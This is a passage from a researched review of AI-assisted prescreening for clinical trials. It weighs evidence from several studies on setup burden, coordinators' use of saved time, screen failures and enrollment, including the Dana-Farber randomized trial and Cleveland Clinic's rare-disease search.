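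The efficiency score seems inconsistent with the 55% cut in decision time at the National Cancer Institute. But that experiment timed only the last step of a review, while the questionnaire asked about the whole review, and its respondents came from several kinds of workplace. The sample is also so small that the efficiency score would have been above 4 if one person had answered 5 instead of 2.

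A middling score for confidence is not necessarily a bad result, because reviewers who become more confident without becoming more accurate are likely to check less. The near-perfect 4.92 for content safety is little evidence of good screening, because it measures only whether reviewers agreed that they had seen no violent, offensive or otherwise harmful content. A reviewer could agree with that and still think that many of the recommended trials were wrong for the patient.

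### Why people stop looking

La Rosa and colleagues interviewed a statistician who expected staff to give up on a system that produced too many false positives: "After a while people don't even look any more." According to Kehl, this had already happened at Dana-Farber, where earlier notifications of genomic matches mostly concerned patients who were not ready for a trial, and clinicians became annoyed and ignored them. A low PPV therefore adds reviews and makes people less attentive to the true candidates among them.

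Staff can stop reading a tool's output without telling anyone. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomized trial at Dana-Farber in which no physician opted out of the AI-triggered emails, but physicians answered the survey in only about 12% of them. Some physicians may have read the email and skipped the survey. A lack of complaints is poor evidence that staff still use a tool, so a site that wants to know has to measure how often they open its output.

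The coordinators at Cincinnati Children's Hospital who worked with ACTES, the emergency department system, rated it between 4.5 and 4.7 out of 5 for ease of use. But when Ni and colleagues asked whether they would like to use it frequently, the average was only 2.4 in the first survey and 3.2 in the last. The coordinators complained that some recommendations came too late and others were inconsistent. The researchers traced the inconsistency to mistakes such as the system missing the "no" in a note. At first the coordinators also could not hide trials that were not enrolling that day, but the developers fixed this.

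The South Carolina coordinators worried about both kinds of error, unsuitable patients on the list and suitable ones missing from it. They told Goodwin's team that they would trust a tool more if they could see where in the record it had found each fact, if its designers worked with them, and if it proved accurate in use. Most of the French interviewees wanted alerts inside the software they already used, but all three developers in that study had built separate programs that require someone to type in the patient's details.

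### Work that timing studies leave out

That typing is easy to overlook. When Fang and colleagues measured how quickly TrialGPT 2.0 produced its recommendations, they started timing after the user had entered the patient's information. Much of the other work happens before the first patient or between patients, so a study that times individual reviews will miss it.

**Setting up a trial.** For the South Carolina prototype, a clinical trialist and informatics staff had to link the criteria of four trials to items in the hospital's data, while clinical annotators helped prepare the software to read notes. Even "fever" required a decision, because the record might contain a diagnosis code, a high temperature or both. Language models can read criteria as written, which removes some of this work, but they still need instructions. RECTIFIER's developers refined their prompts using the records of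 382 patients. Each site that used TrialGPT 2.0 had a written matching policy, developed with clinicians, with instructions such as to prefer treatment trials to diagnostic studies.

Ni and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess what ACTES cost to set up. If, for example, preparing and testing the software for one trial takes 40 hours, and it then saves ten minutes per chart, the site must screen 240 charts to break even. Ruth's coordinator has only 200, so the software would take more time than it saved. A site can reduce setup time by reusing earlier work, since trials in the same disease often share criteria.

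**Keeping the trial list current.** The sites using TrialGPT 2.0 refresh their lists of trials every week, because trials open, close and fill up. An oncologist at one center told La Rosa and colleagues that the center had given up updating its list of phase I trials. In *Development and Evaluation of a Human-in-the-Loop Data Curation Training Program* (Hung, 2026), ten undergraduates spent ten months preparing 2,503 entries on cancer trials at five Californian centers for LookUpTrials, a trial-finding platform with AI features. Other students reviewed the entries, and program leads settled unclear cases. The study did not compare the entries with a reference standard, so their accuracy is unknown.

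**Retesting after a change.** Fang and colleagues advise sites to treat any substantial change to the language model, its instructions, the trial list or the matching policy as a new version, and to test it locally before clinical use. Sites can't prevent every change, since the company that supplies the model may withdraw it. Each test needs a set of correct answers, which can take experts many hours to produce. A protocol amendment creates similar work. If the sponsor relaxes a limit on liver function, staff must update the software's criteria, check that it applies them correctly, and rerun it on patients it rejected under the old limit.

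**Training and oversight.** *Reimagining the Clinical Research Coordinator in the Age of AI* (Arakaki, Brathwaite and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in a professional journal, recommends training experienced coordinators as "super users" who can spot where a tool fails. It also recommends a compliance manager at each site to oversee the use of AI. It cites a finding that 74% of coordinators are considering a change of job or career, so a site may have to repeat the training often. Regenstrief's *Collaborative Impact* gives an idea of the staff involved in introducing AI screening at Indiana University Health. It lists training sessions for trial nurses and physicians, a technical audit, an IT team and a separate evaluation that covers the burden on clinicians.

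A large hospital can spread this work over dozens of trials, but at a small site with two or three, it could take more time than AI screening saves on reading.

### Whether patients get the time

In a commentary, Arakaki and colleagues argue that automating routine tasks will free coordinators to spend more time with patients. This hope is common, and it is reasonable because coordinators say obtaining truly informed consent takes human judgment and empathy. Arakaki and colleagues do not measure how coordinators use the time saved.

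Ni and colleagues did measure it in their observations of coordinators in Cincinnati. The published percentages convert to minutes as follows:

| Activity in a two-hour session | Without ACTES | With ACTES | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patient screening | 57.1 min | 39.0 min | −18.1 min |
| Administrative tasks for studies | 13.1 min | 19.0 min | +5.9 min |
| Work-related conversations | 7.9 min | 12.6 min | +4.7 min |
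| Email and web browsing | 10.6 min | 13.3 min | +2.8 min |
| Waiting | 2.2 min | 4.0 min | +1.8 min |
| Carrying out study procedures | 6.4 min | 7.1 min | +0.7 min |
| Introducing studies, consent and other patient contact | 1.3 min | 1.7 min | +0.4 min |

Of the 18 minutes saved, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on extra contact with patients, or just over a minute if study procedures such as interviews and sample collection are included. Neither increase was statistically significant. Time spent on email and web browsing increased by more than patient contact and study procedures combined.

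Patients may still have benefited indirectly, since the administrative tasks included preparing supplies and the conversations may have been about their care. Coordinators in an emergency department also can't easily spend the time they save with patients, because they can talk only to eligible families who are there at the time, and each trial enrolled about three patients a week on average. In a cancer clinic, where a consent discussion can be long and patients return for months, a coordinator with 18 spare minutes would have more chances to spend them with someone like Ruth.

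## Whether better prescreening changes final decisions and enrollment

A site that adopts AI-assisted screening may find more candidates, make more final eligibility decisions correctly or enroll more patients, and it can do any one without the others. Most of the evidence concerns finding candidates. Of the 121 studies that Yin and colleagues reviewed, 77% were retrospective, and fewer than half applied their tool to an actual trial. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, also notes that most studies have measured how accurately AI matches patients to trials compared with manual screening by physicians.

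### How prescreening errors reach the final decision

Suppose a coordinator prescreens 2,000 patients, of whom 200 are eligible. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, she passes 160 eligible patients and 180 ineligible ones. Half of each group consent. Formal screening then catches 95% of the ineligible patients, and everyone else enrolls. AI could improve her work in two ways:

| | Patients at formal screening | Failures at formal screening | Ineligible patients enrolled | Eligible patients enrolled |
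|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator alone | 170 | 85.5 (50%) | 4.5 | 80 |
| AI halves her false inclusions | 125 | 42.8 (34%) | 2.3 | 80 |
| AI halves her false exclusions | 180 | 85.5 (48%) | 4.5 | 90 |

Halving the false inclusions spares 43 people a failed screening visit but adds no eligible participants. Halving the false exclusions adds ten eligible participants but barely changes the failure rate. It is therefore hard to judge false inclusions from enrollment figures or false exclusions from failure rates. A coordinator can also lower her failure rate without becoming more accurate, by passing only the patients she is surest about.

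To find out whether AI assistance makes final decisions more accurate, researchers would have to compare failures at formal screening and, above all, the number of ineligible patients enrolled. No published study appears to have compared manual and AI-assisted chart review on either outcome. The claim that AI assistance improves final eligibility decisions is therefore an inference from prescreening results.

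One reason for the gap may be that studies would need to be large. A trial would need about 1,100 patients per group at formal screening to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the screen failure rate from 25% to 20%, and about 2,300 enrolled patients per group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in the share of ineligible participants from 2% to 1%. The randomized RECTIFIER trial, one of the largest in the field, produced 742 candidates and 54 enrollments. But sites already record screen failures, and sponsors' monitors check the eligibility of enrolled patients, so several hospitals using the same software could pool their existing figures.

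### Failures at formal screening

Some trials have plenty of room for improvement. *Audit of screen failure in 15 randomised studies*, which covers cancer trials in a low- or middle-income country, reports that 3,815 of 7,481 screened patients (51%) failed screening. The rate was 27% in one trial and 78% in another.

The two closest comparisons of screening with and without AI come from eye clinics, where the software measured images instead of reading charts. Both concern geographic atrophy, a disease in which patches of the retina waste away. Trials usually accept only patients whose patches are within a certain size range, and doctors can't easily judge the size by eye.

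*Pilot study on the use of AI to identify and pre-screen patients*, by Pearlman, Goldberg and colleagues, describes software that four of the 46 sites in a Boehringer Ingelheim trial used to search their routine scans. Staff checked the medical records of the patients it proposed and also kept recruiting in their usual ways. Among the patients formally screened at these four sites, 38% of the 13 found through the software failed screening, compared with 69% of the 28 found without it. At the other sites, 59% of 295 patients failed.

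The difference is large, but the groups are tiny. The reported p-value of 0.059 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. The team did not randomly assign patients to the two routes, and it included employees of the sponsor and of Bitfount, which makes the software.

The sites with the software also enrolled more patients, a reported average of 4.5 compared with 1.9 elsewhere. The software had identified eight of their 17 participants. Without those eight, the four sites would have averaged about 2.3, close to the average elsewhere, which is consistent with the software having added patients. But staff might have found some of the eight anyway, and sites that volunteer for a pilot may be keener to recruit.

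Saunders, Slater and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Deployment of a Prescreening Algorithm for Geographic Atrophy*, had a stronger design because specialists at a reading center judged every eye, including those that the AI-assisted review had rejected. Retina specialists at one clinic submitted 107 eyes from 62 patients whom they expected to fit a trial's size limits:

| | Reading center: eligible | Reading center: ineligible | Total |
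|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted review: eligible | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| AI-assisted review: ineligible | 1 | 26 | 27 |
| Total | 68 | 39 | 107 |

If the clinic had sent the reading center only the 80 eyes that passed prescreening, the center would have rejected 13, or 16%. Saunders and colleagues compare this with a 25% failure rate for the traditional method, but they don't explain that figure. By their counts, the reading center rejected 39 of the 107 eyes, or 36%, so the improvement may be larger than they report. Prescreening would have excluded one of the 68 eligible eyes.

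This is good evidence that AI can reduce failures on a criterion that staff have no practical way to measure. It is much weaker evidence about reading charts, where a coordinator can look up Ruth's previous treatments herself, and the hard part is finding and interpreting them. The reading center also judged only the images, so a patient whose eye passed could still have failed another criterion.

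Failures at formal screening can be rare without AI. Riotto, Lamanna and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging structured EMR data for efficient patient prescreening*, describe recruitment at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for a trial in another form of macular degeneration. A simple database search narrowed 13,576 patients to 2,365 entries, one for each eye. Staff then reviewed the notes and scans for every entry, phoned patients to ask whether they could attend the visits, and rejected 73% of the entries. All 48 patients who had formal screening met the criteria, and 47 joined the trial.

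None of the 48 patients failed screening, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the study had no comparison group. Still, the result suggests that human review contributes a lot. Each formal screening visit costs an estimated £2,500, so the hospital had good reason to spend staff time on that review. A site that used AI to shorten it could save hours of reading but lose some of the savings to failed visits. Riotto and colleagues do not report rechecking the 1,718 rejected entries, so nobody knows how many eligible patients the staff turned away.

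### The Dana-Farber randomized trial

The largest randomized trial to measure enrollment found no significant effect. Kehl and colleagues at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute studied 20,707 patients with solid tumors whose DNA the institute had sequenced. From January 2023 to June 2024, software analyzed each new scan report for two thirds of them. One model assessed whether the cancer had grown, and another estimated the chance that the patient would start a new drug treatment within 30 days. When both results were high enough, the patient's oncologist received an email listing trials that matched the tumor's genetics. Oncologists received no such emails for the remaining third, who formed the control group.

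The published percentages convert to these counts:

| | Emails | No emails |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 13,802 | 6,905 |
| Consented to a treatment trial | 409 (2.96%) | 179 (2.59%) |
| Enrolled in a treatment trial | 304 (2.20%) | 140 (2.03%) |
| Consented but did not enroll | 105 (26% of those who consented) | 39 (22%) |

The difference in enrollment was 0.18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.58. The losses in the last row include patients who consented and then proved ineligible, so this row is the closest thing to a randomized comparison of failures at formal screening. There is no sign in it that the emails reduced those failures. The slightly higher figure in the email group could easily be due to chance, and some patients may have dropped out for reasons other than ineligibility.

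Only 2,127 of the 20,707 patients ever met the software's two conditions, so emails could not have helped most patients, which diluted any effect. But enrollment was also almost the same among those 2,127 patients, at 18.1% with emails and 18.5% without. The confidence interval for this group rules out an increase of more than about three percentage points.

One secondary result did favor the emails. Among patients who started a new drug treatment, 27.5% in the email group consented to a trial, compared with 23.3% in the control group (p = 0.04). The researchers made many such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so one significant result by chance would be unsurprising. The difference in enrollment among these patients, 22.7% compared with 20.1%, was not significant.

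### What the software had not checked

The Dana-Farber models predicted cancer growth and a change in treatment. They did not judge whether a patient met all of a trial's criteria. Ruth's growing tumor might have triggered an email, but the software would not have checked whether she had brain metastases or how many lines of treatment she had received.

The trial included a check on what this left out. For a random half of the patients in the email group, a research assistant read the record before each email went out and withheld it if the patient had a common reason for exclusion. He rejected 269 of 1,158 emails, or 23%:

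| Reason for withholding the email | Number |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled brain metastases | 96 |
| No measurable disease | 76 |
| The AI was wrong | 46 |
| New treatment already started | 30 |
| ECOG score above 2 | 15 |
| Patient in hospice care | 11 |
| More than one primary cancer | 3 |

(The numbers add up to 277, presumably because some emails had more than one reason.) Only 46 of the rejections, about 17%, came from errors in what the software was built to do. Most of the others concerned facts that an eligibility screening system should check but this one did not. The research assistant checked only for common exclusions, so some patients in the remaining 889 emails probably failed a criterion specific to the trial.

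Consent and enrollment were no different in the half with this manual check. An oncologist who receives an email about a patient with uncontrolled brain metastases presumably already knows about the metastases and ignores the email. The check may have spared oncologists some irrelevant emails, but it could not make them act on the rest.

The predictions were useful but far from certain. About 9% of scan reports preceded a new treatment within 30 days. At the chosen threshold, the treatment model identified 52% of these reports, and 35% of its positive predictions were correct. Oncologists who answered the survey rated it more favorably. They agreed in 71% of responses that a new treatment was likely, and in another 11% they said it had already begun. But most emails received no response.

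The trial is therefore strong evidence that well-timed emails about genetically matched trials have little effect at a large research hospital. It is much weaker evidence about AI-assisted screening, in which a coordinator uses the AI's judgment of the criteria to decide whom to approach. Kehl's team notes that many of the oncologists probably already knew the trials in their own field. Kehl's slides for a later talk list other barriers that the emails did not address, such as trial complexity, extra biopsies, and patients' and doctors' preferences.

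### Is the obstacle now after matching?

Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), in *From matching to facilitation*, generalize from the Dana-Farber result to the whole field. They build matching software and recruit patients at a cancer center in Jerusalem that runs more than 120 trials. In their view, AI now matches patients to trials nearly as well as experts do, yet fewer than 5% of adults with cancer join a trial, a share that has barely changed in two decades. They conclude that better matching alone will not raise enrollment much, because patients drop out at later steps.

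Matching a patient to a trial is useful only when the patient needs a new treatment. Someone then has to raise the trial during an appointment, which depends on whether the whole team treats research as part of care. A consent discussion takes 60 to 90 minutes, but an appointment lasts only 15 to 20. The patient may prefer a proven treatment or be too tired for extra visits. Hospitals and doctors also have financial and academic reasons to favor some trials over others.

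Yaacov and colleagues want AI to help with these steps. Software could show trials next to standard treatments while the oncologist chooses, check travel and insurance before she mentions a trial, and prepare plain-language summaries to inform patients before the consent discussion. It could also record why patients decline. If most refusals at a site concern travel, for example, it could rank distant trials lower.

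The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the conclusion suggests. The authors list barriers from experience at their own center and don't measure how many patients each one keeps from enrolling. Language models that can read charts are recent, so most of the two decades of flat enrollment came before them. The figure given for near-expert matching, 87.3%, is the first TrialGPT's accuracy on single criteria. If errors were independent, a system that accurate would judge 13 criteria all correctly for only about 17% of patients. The Dana-Farber software did not check most eligibility criteria, so its failure cannot show that accurate eligibility screening would also fail. Yaacov and colleagues concede that the trial tested one way of delivering information and cannot rule out other gaps in what doctors know.

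The main evidence that better prescreening can increase enrollment comes from the randomized RECTIFIER trial at Mass General Brigham, in which AI-assisted screening nearly doubled enrollment. Most candidates never joined, as Yaacov and colleagues would predict, but the longer list of candidates still produced more participants.

The two positions are compatible, because enrollment is the number of candidates multiplied by the share who join. If 7% join, 284 candidates yield 20 participants and 458 yield 32. A site could also reach 32 with the original 284 candidates by raising the share who join to about 11%. Which is easier depends on the site. AI can add candidates nobody knew about where staff leave many charts unread, but there may be few to add where oncologists already know their patients and the open trials, as at Dana-Farber.

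The trials also differed in what happened after the software screened patients. In the RECTIFIER trial, patient navigators phoned everyone judged eligible. At Dana-Farber, oncologists received an email that they could ignore if they were busy. This difference supports Yaacov and colleagues' broader point that somebody has to act on a match, but the trials covered such different diseases and treatments that other explanations are possible.

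### More candidates but not more participants in Cleveland

In a heart failure study, Cleveland Clinic used software from Dyania Health to search for patients with transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a rare disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. According to Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility*, the software processed 1,476 records in under a week and proposed 46 patients. Investigators reviewed all 46 and judged 30 ready to recruit. Routine screening had found 14 in the previous 90 days.

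| | AI-assisted screening | Routine screening |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 7 days | 90 days |
| Patients ready to recruit | 30 | 14 |
| Enrolled | 7 | 10 |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found | 23% | 71% |

The enrollment figures come from a press release by the clinic and the company, *AI-driven chart review accurately identifies potential rare disease trial participants* (2026). AI-assisted screening found twice as many candidates but led to fewer enrollments. The site had reached its recruitment target and stopped enrolling, so some of the 30 candidates found with AI may not have had the chance to join. Only 60% of them already had a heart failure specialist, compared with 93% of the other candidates, and patients without one may take longer to reach and persuade.

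That difference could also be the main benefit. Of the patients identified by AI, 37% were Black, compared with 7% (one of 14) of those identified by routine screening. A trial that would meet its target with or without AI may still gain from recruiting people who don't go to specialists' clinics.

Routine screening had also found only one of the 30. The other 13 routine candidates may have joined the trial or become unavailable before the AI search, or the software may have missed them. In an audit, physicians checked 200 of the rejected records and disagreed with two rejections, which the clinic reports as a negative predictive value of 99%. But a 1% error rate across the roughly 1,440 rejections means about 14 wrongly rejected patients, a substantial number next to 30 recruitable ones. With only two errors in the sample, the true total could be anywhere from about two to 50. The clinic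 is an investor in Dyania and may also profit from sales of the software.

### Recommendations at the Chicago tumor board

TrialGPT 2.0 had a clearer effect on what doctors recommended. When the tumor board at the University of Illinois in Chicago reviewed 27 patients between February and July 2026, the AI's suggestions raised the number with at least one recommended trial from 11 to 21. The AI alone had found 37 of the 54 trials that the board recommended. For six patients, neither the AI nor the clinical reviewers found a trial worth recommending.

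Fang and colleagues measured no outcomes after the recommendation, such as contact with patients, formal screening, consent or enrollment. If ten more patients had a recommended trial, about two more would enroll at the rate of Cleveland's AI-identified patients, and fewer than one at the rate in the RECTIFIER trial. Even a real effect on enrollment would have been almost impossible to detect in a group this small.

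Even when patients seemed eligible for a trial, the board had to judge whether to recommend it, and it passed over most of these trials. Some treatments were too intensive for a frail patient, and in other cases a standard treatment or a better-targeted trial looked preferable. Sometimes the evidence linking the tumor's biomarker to the drug was weak. Some doctors had asked the board about a diagnosis rather than treatment.

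In three cases, the AI read the criteria literally and discounted options that the board valued. One patient had received chemotherapy after a misdiagnosis, and another had taken an extra drug between the required treatment and the trial. In the third case, the AI gave low ranks to trials that suited the tumor because the patient was in poor general condition and had other severe illnesses, including advanced dementia. The board kept those trials as options to discuss. The AI's ranking was too strict if the aim was to give the doctors ideas, but it could have been a fair forecast of enrollment, since a patient with advanced dementia may be unable to give consent or complete the visits.

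Time also limits what a recommendation can achieve. One more patient, referred in April, died before the board could meet.

### Studies designed to measure enrollment

The Memorial Sloan Kettering team that developed MSK-MATCH planned to start a prospective study in January 2026 in the hospital's breast radiation oncology service. Doctors alternate monthly between the AI-assisted workflow and usual care. In the AI months, the system screens every new patient before the first visit, a coordinator decides the cases it refers to her, and each doctor receives one summary before the week's clinic. Doctors therefore receive the trial options just before the appointment where they can discuss them, which addresses part of the timing problem Yaacov and colleagues describe.

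The main outcome is the share of patients who join any of the service's treatment trials within 60 days of their first visit. With 2,500 visits, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.57 percentage points, or about 20 extra participants if half of the visits fall in months with AI. Comparing each doctor's months with and without AI removes the effect of differences between doctors. But a doctor who learns about a trial from the AI's summary may remember it in a later month without AI, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

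The team expected to do an interim analysis after 1,250 visits, around June 2026, but does not appear to have published any results. The planned secondary outcomes are the number of patient–trial pairs screened and the cost per pair. They do not include failures at formal screening, so the study could show that AI assistance raises enrollment without showing whether it makes eligibility decisions more accurate.

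The registry entry for Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *ACTIVATE* describes a larger randomized study of about 70,000 patients, which had not started enrolling by May 2026. The study will again email oncologists when a cancer has grown and a new treatment seems likely, but it will use a new system, MatchMiner-AI, and the emails will contain a ranked list of trials. According to Kehl's slides, this system can also match patients who have no genetic data, and trials that do not select patients by their genes.

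Oncologists in the control group can look up the same system's suggestions on a website. ACTIVATE will therefore test whether emailing the suggestions works better than just making them available, and a null result would not show that the suggestions are useless. If the emails raise enrollment this time, broader matching would be one likely explanation.

After the first trial, Kehl's team suggested that oncologists outside research hospitals may have more to gain because they are less likely to know which trials are open. SWOG's *TrialMatch* (2026) announces another study that may reach some of them. SWOG, a cancer research network, is testing a trial-finding tool made by Mednet, an online community for oncologists. Mednet began rolling out the tool in August 2026.
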